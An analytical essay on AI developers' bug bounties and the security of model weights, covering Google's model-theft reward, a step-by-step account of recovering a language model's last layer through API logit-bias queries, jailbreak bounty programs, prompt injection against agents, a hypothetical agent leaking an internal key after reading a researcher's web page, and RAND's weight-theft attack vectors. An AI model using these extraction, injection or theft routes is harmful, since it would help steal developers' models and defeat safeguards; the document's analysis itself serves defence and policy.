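Google pays mostly for access to the server, whatever is on it. This is clearest with a missing permission check. In one of Google's examples, such a flaw on a google.com domain earns $13,337 if it exposes a user's saved address. If it exposed model weights, the nearest category would be "other data/systems", at $5,000. The general program exists mainly to protect users, so ranking user data higher makes sense for a search engine or an email service, but less so for model weights, which nobody can recall after a leak.

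The $500 is Google's standard amount for a security problem that isn't a technical vulnerability, such as an employee accidentally publishing a confidential document. The panel has discretion over every final amount and would presumably pay more for Gemini's weights than for such a document, but a researcher couldn't count on that.

The reward for model theft therefore adds little to what Google already offered for break-ins. It matters more when someone gets the weights without breaking into a server. The best-studied way to attempt this is to infer the weights from a model's answers.

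### Recovering weights from answers

Model extraction means recovering a model's weights or structure from its answers. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes the first attack to do this precisely on commercial language models. The attack recovered only the last layer.

A language model chooses its next token by giving every token in its vocabulary a score. The last layer calculates those scores by multiplying a matrix of weights, *W*, by a shorter list of numbers that the earlier layers have derived from the prompt:

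scores = *W* × *g*(prompt)

Here *g*(prompt) is the short list. Its length, *h*, is called the model's width, and it is much smaller than the vocabulary. The largest model in Meta's first LLaMA family, for instance, had a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The attack exploits this difference in three steps:

1. The attacker sends more than *h* different prompts and records the full set of scores for each.
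2. Every set of scores comes from only *h* underlying numbers, so after *h* sets, any further set is a combination of earlier ones. The point at which new sets stop adding information reveals the width. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model used as a test, this happened at 2,048, its true width.
3. A standard matrix calculation, singular value decomposition, then turns the recorded scores into *W* × *G*, where *G* is an unknown square matrix with *h* rows.

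The attacker gets the last layer in scrambled form. The attacker cannot work out *G* from the answers, because a model with a different last layer and matching changes to its earlier layers would produce the same answers.

Commercial APIs did not return full sets of scores. OpenAI's returned log probabilities (a transformed version of the scores) for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers add a bias to chosen tokens to make them more likely. Carlini and colleagues added a large bias to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five alongside the token that would normally rank first. They then subtracted the known bias and compared each of the four with that token. Repeating this across the vocabulary gave them every score relative to the top token's, which was enough for the attack.

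The team tested the attack on five OpenAI models available on January 1, 2024. It found the widths of all five, and OpenAI confirmed them. It also extracted the last layer of two older models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12 in queries. It didn't extract that layer from the two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, to protect their weights, but estimated that doing so would cost about $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI asked the team not to publish the widths of the GPT-3.5 Turbo models.

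A result like this would probably earn nothing, because the criteria say "complete". In the LLaMA model above, the last layer accounts for about 262 million of 65 billion parameters, or 0.4 percent. The 2023 criteria left slightly more room to argue for a reward, since the attack recovered the model's exact width, though that is only one of many facts about its architecture, and the weights were exact except for the scrambling. Carlini and colleagues suggested a possible way to undo the scrambling. Companies often store weights rounded to a few bits, and only one unscrambled version would consist entirely of properly rounded numbers. Finding that version is very hard in general, but may not be in every case.

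Google still took the attack seriously, which worked on the API for PaLM 2, then one of its main models. Both Google and OpenAI changed their APIs after the team reported it. By July 2026 the major models no longer accepted the queries the attack relied on, according to *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026). Although the later wording seems to offer no model-theft reward for such a flaw, a panel with full discretion could still pay for it, and perhaps should, since a partial extraction is a warning that a larger one may follow.

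In 2024 the team saw "no obvious methodology" for going beyond a single layer, but researchers have since made progress under laboratory conditions. *Cryptanalytic Extraction on a Single Full Transformer Block with Arbitrary Precision* (2026), published in November, describes an attack that recovers the working parameters of an entire transformer block, the unit that large models stack dozens of times. The block had no positional encoding, the component that tells a model the order of its tokens. The paper cites another method for models with several layers, which assumes that the attacker already knows the positional encoding. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) studies the problem mathematically in a simplified setting and has no immediate practical implications.

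Commercial models are harder to steal. *From Models to Services* (2026), a November survey of attacks on hosted models, still uses the single layer recovered in 2024 as its example of parameters taken from a production system. Recovering a complete model would be far harder, and Google's reward for doing so is $5,000.

### Distillation

Google also uses "model extraction" to mean distillation, which is training a new model on another model's answers. In February 2026, Google (2026) reported "frequent model extraction attacks" of this kind on its models by private companies around the world. Distilling Gemini produces a model that imitates some of Gemini's abilities but has its own weights, so the report is not evidence that anyone has taken Gemini's weights. Google also said in the report that it had not seen direct attacks on frontier models by advanced persistent threat groups, which are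 well-resourced hacking teams that often work for governments.

Distillation falls outside the reward for model theft under either wording, because the student model's weights are neither an exact nor a complete copy of the original's. It may still be the bigger commercial problem. Carlini and colleagues left open whether extraction poses any more danger to developers than distillation already does.

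To Google, research done for the reward can look like an attempt to copy its model. TechInformed describes one distillation campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, which Google disrupted. Google treats such campaigns as a breach of its terms and may respond with legal action. Extracting the last layer of OpenAI's ada took up to 20 million queries, so a well-meaning researcher who tried something similar on Gemini could easily lose her account before she had anything to report.

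### Whether a paid outcome is also permission

Google's reward for stealing a model could be read as an invitation to try. That reading is somewhat plausible, because a company that offers a reward for something presumably expects people to attempt it, and the reward would be pointless if every attempt broke the rules.

The offer doesn't identify any system that a researcher may attack. If Norwood, the invented developer from earlier, promised $5,000 for a complete copy of its weights, that promise wouldn't give researchers any new right to probe its storage server.

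In early 2025, Google also told researchers in its general, Cloud and abuse programs to "only ever target your own accounts" and never to attempt to access anyone else's data. It forbade testing that compromises data that isn't the researcher's own. Gemini's weights are Google's data, so these rules, read literally, would disqualify anyone who copied the weights from a server, even though the reward table lists that outcome. Google probably meant to protect its users' data, but a researcher accused of going too far would have to argue that afterward.

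Google's internal systems don't clearly fall within the general program either. The program covers web services that handle sensitive user data, and a training cluster or a weight store may not be a web service or hold user data. The general rules of February 2025 also contain no safe harbor, though Google may offer one elsewhere.

The reward makes most sense as payment for what a researcher finds through a permitted test. If she sends an ordinary request from her own account and a Google API returns a model's parameters, the test was allowed and Google pays for the finding. Much the same is true of the file-reading flaw, because the public application was a legitimate target and the flaw exposed the weights behind it. But if she used that flaw to move through Google's internal network in search of a weight store, she could not cite a rule that allowed it. Google might still pay her out of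 generosity, as OpenAI paid Hacktron for a flaw it had reached through an excluded forum.

Carlini and colleagues got permission in advance rather than rely on an implied invitation, even for queries to a public API. Nine of the fourteen worked at Google DeepMind, but they ran the extraction on OpenAI's models because those were the only production models for which they could get that permission. They confirmed the results with OpenAI and then deleted the data.

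## Bounties for model behavior

Carlini and colleagues used a public API to recover part of a model, but far more people use the same interface to get answers that a model is supposed to refuse. An input that gets such an answer is called a jailbreak. It can do real harm, for example by getting a model to help with a biological weapon, but it does not extract the model's weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all exclude jailbreaks from their public security bounties, though OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some of them through other programs.

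### Why jailbreaks go elsewhere

OpenAI excluded model safety issues from the security bounty it launched in 2023 because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". According to TechRadar, OpenAI also considered the research needed to investigate them too large for a bounty. An engineer can fix a missing permission check by changing some code, but a jailbreak usually has many variants, and training the model to refuse one may leave the others working.

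Kotsovinos and Flynn want people to report content problems through the feedback function inside each Google product, because it records the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behavior and retrain the model. Google also told researchers that a reward program isn't "the right format" for such problems, because the program's main purpose is to bring in reports of security flaws and abuse, SecurityWeek reported. Jailbreaks and alignment issues should go through product feedback too, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

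Anthropic explains itself least. Its bounty policy sends jailbreaks to an email address but gives no argument for drawing the line there.

Neither OpenAI's reason nor Google's rules out paying for jailbreaks. A bounty form could ask for the model version. OpenAI and Anthropic have also made jailbreaks checkable by choosing a list of forbidden questions in advance and reserving the full reward for a method that gets the model to answer all of them. This determines who has earned the full reward, but it doesn't make the weakness easier to repair.

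### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty opened on March 25, 2026. It runs on Bugcrowd under the same rules as the security bounty, with some additions, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. The top reward is $7,500, for a severe problem that the researcher can consistently reproduce and knows how to fix. OpenAI lists three categories.

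- Agents: An attacker may plant text that hijacks another person's agent, so that it does something harmful or leaks that person's data. This is prompt injection, and it must work at least half the time to qualify. OpenAI also accepts reports of agents that carry out forbidden actions on its own website at scale, or that do other things with plausible and material harm.
- Proprietary information: This covers model answers that return proprietary information related to reasoning, and vulnerabilities that expose any other proprietary information of OpenAI's.
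- Account and platform integrity: Examples include evading a ban, getting past controls against automated use, and manipulating the signals that OpenAI uses to decide whether to trust an account.

A flaw that gives users features or data beyond their permissions belongs in the security bounty instead. Staff from both programs sort the reports and may move them between the two.

OpenAI does not pay for a jailbreak that produces rude language or easily searchable information. It may still pay, case by case, for a flaw outside the three categories if the flaw leads directly to user harm and has a discrete fix. These conditions are close to its 2023 test for an ordinary bug.

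### OpenAI's private campaigns on biological risk

OpenAI pays for jailbreaks in private campaigns on particular harms. The first, OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), opened in July 2025. It offered a reward for a universal jailbreak, here meaning a single prompt that would get ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) set a ten-question challenge for GPT-5 that September.

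The challenge had changed by April 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required the prompt to get five questions answered from a clean chat without triggering moderation. The first person to do this would earn $25,000, and OpenAI could pay smaller amounts for partial success. OpenAI invited a vetted group of biology testers and also took applications. A non-disclosure agreement covered the prompts, the model's answers, the findings and all communications.

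OpenAI (2026) turned this campaign into a continuing private program on July 9 and doubled the reward to $50,000. Applicants must give their name, affiliation and experience, and have an existing ChatGPT account. Those OpenAI accepts must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Testing of GPT-5.5 was due to end on July 27, leaving only GPT-5.6 in scope. OpenAI said it would tell participants about later changes, so the public announcement may not name the model they are testing now. Outsiders may never learn whether anyone has won the $50,000.

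### Anthropic's invited programs

Anthropic already had an invite-only bounty for safety problems in its released models when it announced a second one in August 2024. According to Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, the new program would test safeguards it hadn't yet deployed. It offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in a high-risk area such as cybersecurity or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited applications from people with experience in AI security or jailbreaking, and planned to open the program more widely later.

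Anthropic (2025) raised the maximum to $25,000 in May 2025. Earlier participants returned, and new ones could apply for an invitation. Participants tested an updated version of Constitutional Classifiers, a system that screens conversations with Claude for dangerous content according to a written set of principles. That round ended on May 18, and on May 22 Anthropic moved the participants to a successor program, which covered Claude Opus 4 and other safety systems it might develop. Applications stayed open. Anthropic also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks circulating on public forums, if the jailbreaks concerned biological threats. The announcement doesn't give the successor program's maximum reward.

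Anthropic added another HackerOne program around the beginning of July 2026, when it restored access to its Claude Fable 5 model after the US government lifted export controls. Researchers can use the program to submit jailbreaks that unlock dangerous cybersecurity work in Fable 5. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic thought the episode showed that the industry lacked a consistent way to judge jailbreaks. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention a reward or an invitation requirement.

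The new program came with a draft severity scale from 0 to 4. Anthropic scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could learn of it. A jailbreak that only reproduces what other tools can do scores 0 overall. None of the four measures covers access to Anthropic's own systems.

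Anthropic's 2024, 2025 and 2026 announcements contain no confidentiality terms. Invited researchers probably work under HackerOne's default of strict non-disclosure, but Anthropic may have agreed different terms with them. OpenAI, by contrast, states publicly that its testers are bound by confidentiality.

### What a null result supports

A null result in one of these programs means nobody met the conditions for the reward. Anthropic counted 183 active participants in its first test of the classifiers. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. According to VentureBeat, none of them succeeded.

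In the next test, 339 researchers attacked a demonstration version in more than 300,000 chat interactions from February 3 to 10, 2025. This time, four teams earned a total of $55,000 for universal, near-universal or multiple jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. The demonstration may not have used the same classifiers as the first test, so this doesn't prove that the earlier participants missed something. But it does suggest that a null result from one group of testers on one version of a safeguard may not hold for the next group or version.

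Anthropic has had better results since. Its tests of a second generation of the classifiers took over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, and it reported one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreaks. An external bounty before the launch of Fable 5 found no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours, according to ITPro. Anthropic acknowledged that preventing them completely is probably impossible, VKTR reported.

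Participants in the Fable 5 bounty, using the access it gave them, did not find a universal jailbreak in about 1,000 hours. This is decent evidence that a casual misuser would struggle to find one. It is weaker evidence about what a patient, well-funded team could find, and weaker still about narrow jailbreaks that unlock a single dangerous answer, since a bounty for universal jailbreaks isn't designed to count those.

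The result provides no evidence about whether someone can copy the stored weights. The participants were testing the model's responses, and a thief can copy the file without querying the model. A model that resists every jailbreak could still have its weights in a publicly accessible storage account, and someone who jailbreaks a model may get no closer to its weights.

Stealing the model weights would also remove much of the protection that these programs test. The classifiers are separate from the model, so a thief could run the model without them. In Anthropic's tests of the first-generation classifiers, 86 percent of jailbreak attempts succeeded against an unguarded model and 4.4 percent succeeded with the classifiers on. The second generation includes a check on the model's internal activity, but a thief could leave that out too.

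Anthropic's safety policy has a Deployment Standard for misuse and a separate Security Standard for protecting model weights. The May 2025 bounty tested safeguards for the Deployment Standard. Anthropic also lists a bug bounty among its measures against misuse, along with classifiers and the vetting of users who get unrestricted access.

Bounties for model behavior have one indirect connection to the security of model weights, because a jailbroken model might help an attacker break into a company, including the one that made it. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block penetration testing, the development of working attacks, and even bug bounty work. If they hold, an attacker has one fewer tool, but the defenses around the weights are no stronger.

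### An agent that gives away a key

The line between behavior and security is harder to draw when a model has access to secrets. Suppose Norwood, the invented developer, offers an agent that runs on Norwood's servers. A researcher asks the agent to read a web page she wrote, and the agent's reply includes a key to one of Norwood's internal storage accounts.

By OpenAI's 2023 test, this is an ordinary bug, because Norwood can cancel the key and keep future keys out of the agent's reach. It looks like a jailbreak because the model produced something it shouldn't have, but the key is useful to an attacker whatever the model outputs next.

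If the agent were OpenAI's, the first category of the Safety Bug Bounty would fit badly, because it describes a victim's agent and a user's data, while here the researcher used her own agent and the secret belonged to the company. She could report the key to the safety program as proprietary information or, since it might open data beyond her permissions, to the security bounty. The safety program pays at most $7,500, while the security bounty offers a base payment of up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in one of OpenAI's core products. OpenAI's staff can move the report if she picks the wrong program.

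Applying the 50 percent rule for hijacked agents here would also be a mistake, because an attacker needs to see a key only once. The rule makes sense for an attack that has to work on many users.

Google (2023) accepted reports of extracting a model's hidden instructions only if those instructions contained sensitive information, and a working key would surely qualify. Anthropic doesn't treat the disclosure of such instructions as a cybersecurity risk, and it publishes those of its own models. A researcher who found a key in Claude's instructions would therefore do better to report it as a flaw in Anthropic's infrastructure than as a way to make Claude reveal them.

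The agent might instead belong to an OpenAI employee. That would fit the safety program's first category better, because the employee would be the victim. It could also be more dangerous, since Hacktron's researchers reached internal code through an employee's Codex account. In either case, the risk to the weights depends on which systems the stolen key gives access to.

### Model details as proprietary information

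OpenAI's category for proprietary information could cover findings of very different importance. For example, a researcher might get ChatGPT to write out reasoning that OpenAI normally hides from users, which fits the category almost word for word. A competitor could use the text to train its own model by distillation, but the text reveals none of the weights.

She might instead report a model's width. OpenAI evidently considers this confidential, because it asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish the widths of its GPT-3.5 Turbo models. But if her only evidence is a number ChatGPT gave her, the model may have made it up. She would need to measure the width independently, as that team did. Even then she would have only one fact about the architecture, which could help someone who had already stolen the weights to run them but wouldn't help anyone steal them.

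An error message that names an internal storage account would be of little use to a competitor, but an attacker might value it more because it shows where to look. OpenAI's category doesn't distinguish such a name from a model's width, so the researcher would have to explain in her report what an attacker could do with it.

Weights are proprietary information too, so the category, read literally, includes any vulnerability that exposes them. Google's reward for model theft is similar, with a slightly lower maximum of $5,000. OpenAI probably didn't have weights in mind when it wrote the category, and would presumably move a report of exposed weights to the security bounty, where the finding could earn far more.

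## Ways of reaching weights that the rules exclude

Bounty researchers who follow the rules attack software, but a thief who wants model weights can also phish or bribe an employee, or break into a data center. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all bar researchers from some of these routes, so their programs may test some defenses heavily and others not at all.

### RAND's 38 attack vectors

In its 2024 study of weight theft, RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or ways to reach a model's weights or get closer to them. It interviewed 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at leading AI companies. RAND included most of the vectors because someone had used them in a real attack. It also included some newer attacks on AI systems that most of the experts who commented thought likely, and a few methods of government hackers for which the evidence isn't public.

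Break-ins often combine several methods of attack. RAND describes a breach of the password manager LastPass that began on an employee's personal computer. The attacker got in through a flaw in a media program, which the program's maker had fixed more than two years earlier, and installed software that recorded keystrokes. This captured the employee's password, which the attacker used to reach sensitive LastPass data. A bounty would probably not have uncovered that route, because a company can't reasonably invite strangers to attack its employees' own computers.

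RAND also defined five security levels, according to which attackers a system can probably stop:

1. Amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack at random.
2. Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or don't single out a target.
3. Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, and insiders such as disgruntled employees.
4. Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups.
5. Most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND considered this level unattainable in 2024.

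RAND first recommends bug bounties at level 2. It leaves insiders out of the threats at that level, although it calls them one of the biggest risks to a level 2 system. At level 3, it recommends that penetration testers and an elite outside team test physical security and defenses against insider attacks. A company could therefore run an excellent bounty and still have most of the level 3 work left to do.

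In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the framework to research know-how, listing 44 vectors in nine categories. The 2024 list still fits weights better, because know-how can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen, while terabytes of weights cannot.

### Unpaid methods and forbidden methods

Under its policy of May 7, 2026, Anthropic normally won't reward findings that rely on physical intrusion, compromises involving an insider, social engineering (manipulating people, for example by phishing), account takeovers, or dependency hijacking (getting a company's software to load a malicious component in place of the one it expects). In its research guidelines, Anthropic also forbids attacks on other people's accounts and social engineering of its employees, contractors and representatives.

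Anthropic lists physical intrusion, insider compromises and dependency hijacking only among the findings it doesn't reward, so it doesn't forbid them by name. Its guidelines also require researchers to obey the law, which largely rules out the first two, since burglary and bribery are crimes. It's less clear whether the guidelines allow dependency hijacking. A researcher who published a harmless component to see whether Anthropic's software would load it would probably earn nothing, but she could argue that she had followed the guidelines.

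Anthropic also limits rewards for recent zero-days, by which it means here publicly known flaws with no fix or only a new one. Its policy gives two time limits. Under the program rules, Anthropic decides rewards case by case when the official fix is less than seven days old. Under the list of unrewarded findings, a widely publicized flaw doesn't qualify until the fix has been available for 30 days. A researcher who reports such a flaw 15 days after the fix is released could ask for a normal reward under the first rule, but Anthropic could refuse under the second.

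Google put its exclusions more informally in its general rules of February 2025, which limited the program to "technical vulnerabilities" in its web applications, mobile apps and browser extensions. Google asked researchers not to sneak into its offices, phish its employees, "and so on". "And so on" presumably covers data centers too. Researchers also had to keep to their own accounts. Google made the same requests in its Cloud rules of March 2025.

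Neither set of Google rules mentions insiders, dependency hijacking or recent zero-days. A bribed employee isn't a technical vulnerability, so a report about one would fall outside the program. Dependency hijacking could count as technical, and Google has a separate program for open-source software that may cover it. The rules don't address recent zero-days, but Google accepts reports of outdated software if the researcher explains which known flaws it has and why they matter.

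OpenAI's disclosure policy doesn't name any excluded methods and refers researchers to Bugcrowd for the detailed rules. According to TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*, the exclusions at the April 2023 launch included social engineering, attacks with stolen or leaked credentials, and flaws involving dormant open-source projects. TechTarget adds that the Bugcrowd page had many more, so OpenAI may well have excluded physical intrusion too, even though the article doesn't mention it.

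OpenAI accepted reports of exposed API keys, but an attack that used such a key would have been out of scope. The exclusions probably also apply to the Safety Bug Bounty, because it shares the security bounty's rules.

### The rules compared with RAND's categories

The table shows how the three companies treat each of RAND's nine categories. "Allowed" means researchers may use the method on permitted targets. "Unpaid" means the company normally gives no reward for the method but doesn't forbid it by name. "Unaddressed" means the rules don't mention it. "Unclear" applies only to OpenAI, where accounts of the launch rules don't settle how the method is treated. Most entries require some interpretation, because no company wrote its rules with RAND's categories in mind.

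| RAND's category (number of vectors) | OpenAI, April 2023 | Anthropic, May 2026 | Google, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code (4) | Allowed, except flaws involving dormant open-source projects | Allowed; recent public zero-days often unpaid | Allowed |
| Compromising existing credentials (4) | Social engineering and stolen credentials out of scope | Social engineering and attacks on others' accounts forbidden | Phishing and attacks on others' accounts forbidden |
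| Undermining the access control system (4) | Allowed for flaws in OpenAI's software | Allowed for flaws in Anthropic's software | Allowed for flaws in Google's software |
| Bypassing the main security system (3) | Probably allowed | Allowed, with a working demonstration | Allowed |
| AI-specific attacks (5) | Allowed if they affect the security of a listed service; model extraction unclear | Allowed for flaws in code; model extraction unaddressed | Allowed for flaws in code and for model extraction; distillation breaches Google's terms |
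| Nontrivial access to data or networks (3) | Unclear | Eavesdropping forbidden; the rest unaddressed | Unaddressed |
| Physical access (7) | Unclear | Unpaid | Office entry forbidden; data centers not named |
| Supply chain attacks (3) | Mostly unclear | Dependency hijacking unpaid; the rest mostly unaddressed | Vendors' systems not authorized; dependency hijacking unaddressed |
| Human intelligence (5) | Social engineering out of scope; the rest unclear | Insider compromises unpaid; social engineering forbidden | Phishing forbidden; insiders unaddressed |

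The categories mostly open to researchers are those that concern software, with the main exception of stolen credentials. Even in that category, one of RAND's four vectors, expanding a small amount of initial access, is ordinary bounty work. Hacktron's researchers did this when they went from OpenAI's help forum to its internal code.

An attacker can bypass the main security system through a mistake such as a storage account that someone has left open or a forgotten second copy of the weights. Researchers may report such a mistake if they can see it from a permitted target. They can't search for forgotten copies inside a network they aren't allowed to enter, so in practice a bounty covers only mistakes exposed to the internet.

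OpenAI's 2023 rules excluded model answers, except for problems with a "directly verifiable security impact" on a listed service, according to TechTarget. Some AI-specific attacks would therefore have qualified, such as a prompt that made a model run an attacker's code on OpenAI's servers. The code underneath the models may get less attention. RAND noted in 2024 that researchers kept reporting serious flaws in the drivers for AI chips, and that no public bounty covered those drivers.

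"Nontrivial access" covers methods such as wiretaps, reaching a computer that has no network connection, and side channels (reading secrets from a machine's power use, radio emissions or timing). Side channels leak so little data that many of RAND's experts doubted anyone could extract a complete set of weights through one, though a short encryption key is a more realistic target.

### Ordinary reasons for the exclusions

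These exclusions probably overlap with RAND's list because the companies adopted common bug bounty rules, not because they are hiding their weakest points. Bans on phishing, physical entry, overloading a service and tampering with other people's accounts are standard, even at companies that have never trained a model. Google's request not to sneak into its offices covers researchers testing YouTube and Blogger as well as those testing deepmind.com. Anthropic lists physical intrusion alongside missing cookie settings, which suggests that it didn't write the rule specifically to protect model weights.

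The bans on phishing and physical tests protect people. Phishing deceives employees who never agreed to take part, and a successful test can leave one of them afraid of losing their job. Physical tests are more dangerous, because a guard who finds a stranger in a server room can't tell a researcher from a thief. A company can manage that risk by choosing one team and telling a few managers in advance, which it can't do when it invites the public to take part.

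The ban on using other people's accounts protects customers' privacy. A company can allow tests of its own software, but it has no good way to consent on behalf of the customer whose messages a researcher would read.

Testing can also infringe the rights of outside companies. Google tells researchers that vendors or partners run some Google-branded services and that it "can't authorize" tests on the owners' behalf. Google pays $100 to $500 for problems in outside products that it has set up badly. OpenAI requires tests of MCP, a standard for connecting models to outside tools, to respect the terms of service of any third party involved. Dependency hijacking could also affect other organizations, which might load the planted component. Attackers hijacked a component of the test version of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models, and their malicious replacement collected data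 from the computers of people who installed it.

The law limits what a company can allow. A developer that rents space in a data center can't give outside researchers permission to enter the building. The US Justice Department's policy on good-faith research concerns hacking charges, so it would do little to protect a researcher who broke in or bribed someone.

Some exclusions avoid bad incentives. If a company paid for insider compromises, an employee could give a friend a password and split the reward. If it paid for newly public zero-days, it would get many nearly identical reports while its engineers were already installing the fix. A waiting period prevents this, but attackers can use a flaw during that period, starting the day it becomes public. RAND notes that attackers have often exploited flaws in VPN products within days of a fix.

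Google also excludes newly acquired companies for six months, to allow time for an internal review. This too is a sensible rule for a bounty, but a thief could get in through a recent acquisition whose systems Google had already connected to its own.

### What a clean record can't show

If a company has never received a report of a route to its weights, that record is useful evidence only about the routes that researchers were free to try. Suppose that 500 researchers test the chat application of Norwood, the invented developer, and that each has a 1 percent chance of finding a certain flaw if it exists. If their chances are independent, the probability that all of them miss it is

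0.99^500 ≈ 0.007,

or about 0.7 percent. A clean record would then be strong evidence that the flaw isn't there. With 1,000 researchers, the probability falls to about 0.004 percent.

Now suppose Norwood's employees are easy to phish. The rules forbid phishing, so each researcher has no chance of demonstrating the weakness, and the probability that all of them miss it is 1^500, or 100 percent. Adding another 500 researchers makes no difference. Norwood would see the same clean record whether its staff were very good or terrible at spotting phishing.

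The same applies to physical break-ins, bribery and extortion, attacks through vendors, and wiretaps. Physical access and human intelligence alone account for 12 of RAND's 38 vectors, and neither Anthropic nor Google normally rewards researchers for showing that any of them works against its weights. OpenAI excludes at least social engineering and stolen credentials. RAND's 12 vectors include both bribery and a military takeover, so their number doesn't measure risk, but some of the excluded methods are common. RAND reports that an attacker breached Uber in 2022 by phishing alone, even though Uber used a second login check.

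Strong software security can't make up for these gaps. RAND warns that attack categories are often independent paths to the weights, so extra spending on one doesn't compensate for a weakness in another. RAND's experts broadly agreed about how feasible the ordinary digital attacks were, but their views varied widely on physical access, supply chains, human intelligence and nontrivial access to networks. Bounties therefore provide most of their evidence where experts already agree, rather than where outside evidence would be most useful.

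Even for permitted methods, a clean record is stronger evidence of security against some attackers than against others. RAND found that buyers paid between $10,000 and $2.5 million for a zero-day, depending on the platform, so someone who finds one in widely used software may earn more by selling it than by reporting it. RAND also cites an earlier estimate that outsiders take a median of five years to discover a zero-day that an attacker already has. A well-funded government could hold several flaws that no bounty researcher has found.

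The public may not be able to tell whether a record is clean. When its bounty program launched, OpenAI forbade researchers to disclose the vulnerabilities they submitted, according to TechTarget. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, told TechTarget that the best researchers refuse such terms when payment isn't guaranteed. If she is right, the rule may have kept some skilled people out of the program. Anthropic supports publication but asks researchers to wait for its written confirmation.

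A flaw found through a bounty can still reveal something about an excluded method. A phisher who took over the same Codex account as Hacktron's team could have reached the same internal code. The team's finding therefore showed some of the damage that successful phishing could do, but not how likely OpenAI's employees were to fall for it.

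## How far a researcher may go after getting in

A flaw in a public product can be the first step towards a company's model weights. A bounty's limit on exploitation sets how far a researcher may go once she has shown that a flaw works, and so whether she can test the later steps. Hacktron's researchers went well past their first flaw, from a help forum to OpenAI's internal code, and OpenAI still paid them. Anthropic's and Google's written rules would have required them to stop much sooner.

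### Proof, data and further systems

Anthropic's policy of May 7, 2026 has the most detailed limit. It tells researchers not to exploit a flaw "beyond what is minimally required to reasonably prove" that it exists, which includes leaving alone any data the flaw exposes. Researchers may not deliberately read messages or files on Anthropic's systems. If they read any by accident, they must say so in their report, and they may not download or keep anything.

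No clause explicitly mentions moving from one system to another. The rule on minimal proof seems to forbid it in most cases, because a researcher has usually proved the first flaw before she uses it to enter a second system. But Anthropic's rules on chained flaws and core assets favor a researcher who can show what a flaw leads to, so someone who stops at the first flaw may earn less than someone who takes one more step. Anthropic doesn't explain how to show what that step would lead to without taking it.

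Google tries to remove researchers' reason to go further after finding a flaw. In its general rules of February 2025, it asks them to report a potential security issue as soon as they find it. The reward panel then works out the greatest harm the flaw could do and pays accordingly. Google says it routinely pays more for useful reports when the researcher missed part of the impact or couldn't fully analyze it.

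The same rules also say, though, that Google judges a flaw's impact on what the report demonstrates "and not on a potential impact". They give the example of API key reports, which Google often rejects for lacking a valid attack scenario. According to Google's *Understanding API key leaks*, some of its keys are public and only control quotas or identify apps, so reporting a leaked key earns no reward by default. It can earn one if the key opens private information or gives an attacker some other advantage. A researcher who finds an unfamiliar key may not be able to tell which kind it is without trying it.

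OpenAI's limit is harder to determine because OpenAI leaves the details to its bounty page. When the program launched in April 2023, researchers had to avoid violating privacy, disrupting systems, destroying data and harming the user experience (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Those rules don't limit how many systems a researcher may pass through, though the privacy rule would cover much of what she might read in them.

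The Safety Bug Bounty of 2026 sets a clearer limit. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* reports that any account used as a victim must be a test account the researcher owns, and that testing must not put real accounts at risk. Hacktron's team would have broken that rule by using a real employee's Codex account, but its report probably fell under the security bounty, and the rule may apply only to the safety program.

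### What Google told researchers who had got in

Three cases suggest that Google does want researchers to stop early. In March 2021, the security researcher xdavidhu had an access token that worked on several Google projects, three of them still largely unexplored. xdavidhu asked whether to look into those three or stop. Google replied "Please don't continue" 39 minutes later. It already had enough information to fix the problem and set the reward, which was $4,133.70, including a bonus for a well-written report.

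Ezequiel Pereira, a student from Uruguay, got into a development environment for App Engine, Google's service for running other people's applications. He found that some of Google's internal APIs worked from there and reported this, then looked around more and sent a second report. Google then advised him to stop because further tests might "easily break something", SecurityWeek reported.

The most recent case involved much more money. brutecat's *StubZero* describes how leaked debugging information led to remote code execution (the ability to run an attacker's commands) in Google Cloud's production environment. It happened again three months later, and the two findings earned $148,337. VPNCentral's *Researcher Earns $148,337 for Google Cloud Production RCE Vulnerability* reports that, in the first case, Google halted the testing before any code ran on its servers. Google still treated the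 finding as exploitable and paid $60,000 for it.

So Google sometimes pays for a step that the researcher never took, which makes its promise about maximum impact more credible. But Google did not share the rest of its investigation. If one of the three projects that xdavidhu left alone had contained saved model weights, the correspondence with Google could have looked the same.

### Disclosure and safe harbor

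Anthropic supports the publication of flaws, but a researcher may not reveal even a flaw's existence to the public or any third party without Anthropic's written confirmation. The policy sets no deadline of its own for this confirmation, though it refers to HackerOne's disclosure guidelines. The rule is awkward when a flaw lies partly in a vendor's software, because the vendor is a third party. However, Anthropic lets researchers report "similar vulnerabilities" in other organizations' services, which probably covers most such cases.

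OpenAI's 2023 rules also required researchers to keep findings confidential until its security team authorized their release, which it aimed to do within 90 days, according to SiliconANGLE. TechTarget's account of the launch describes a stricter rule, a flat ban on disclosure. Google asks only for reasonable advance notice, not permission, but a researcher who publishes too early usually loses her reward.

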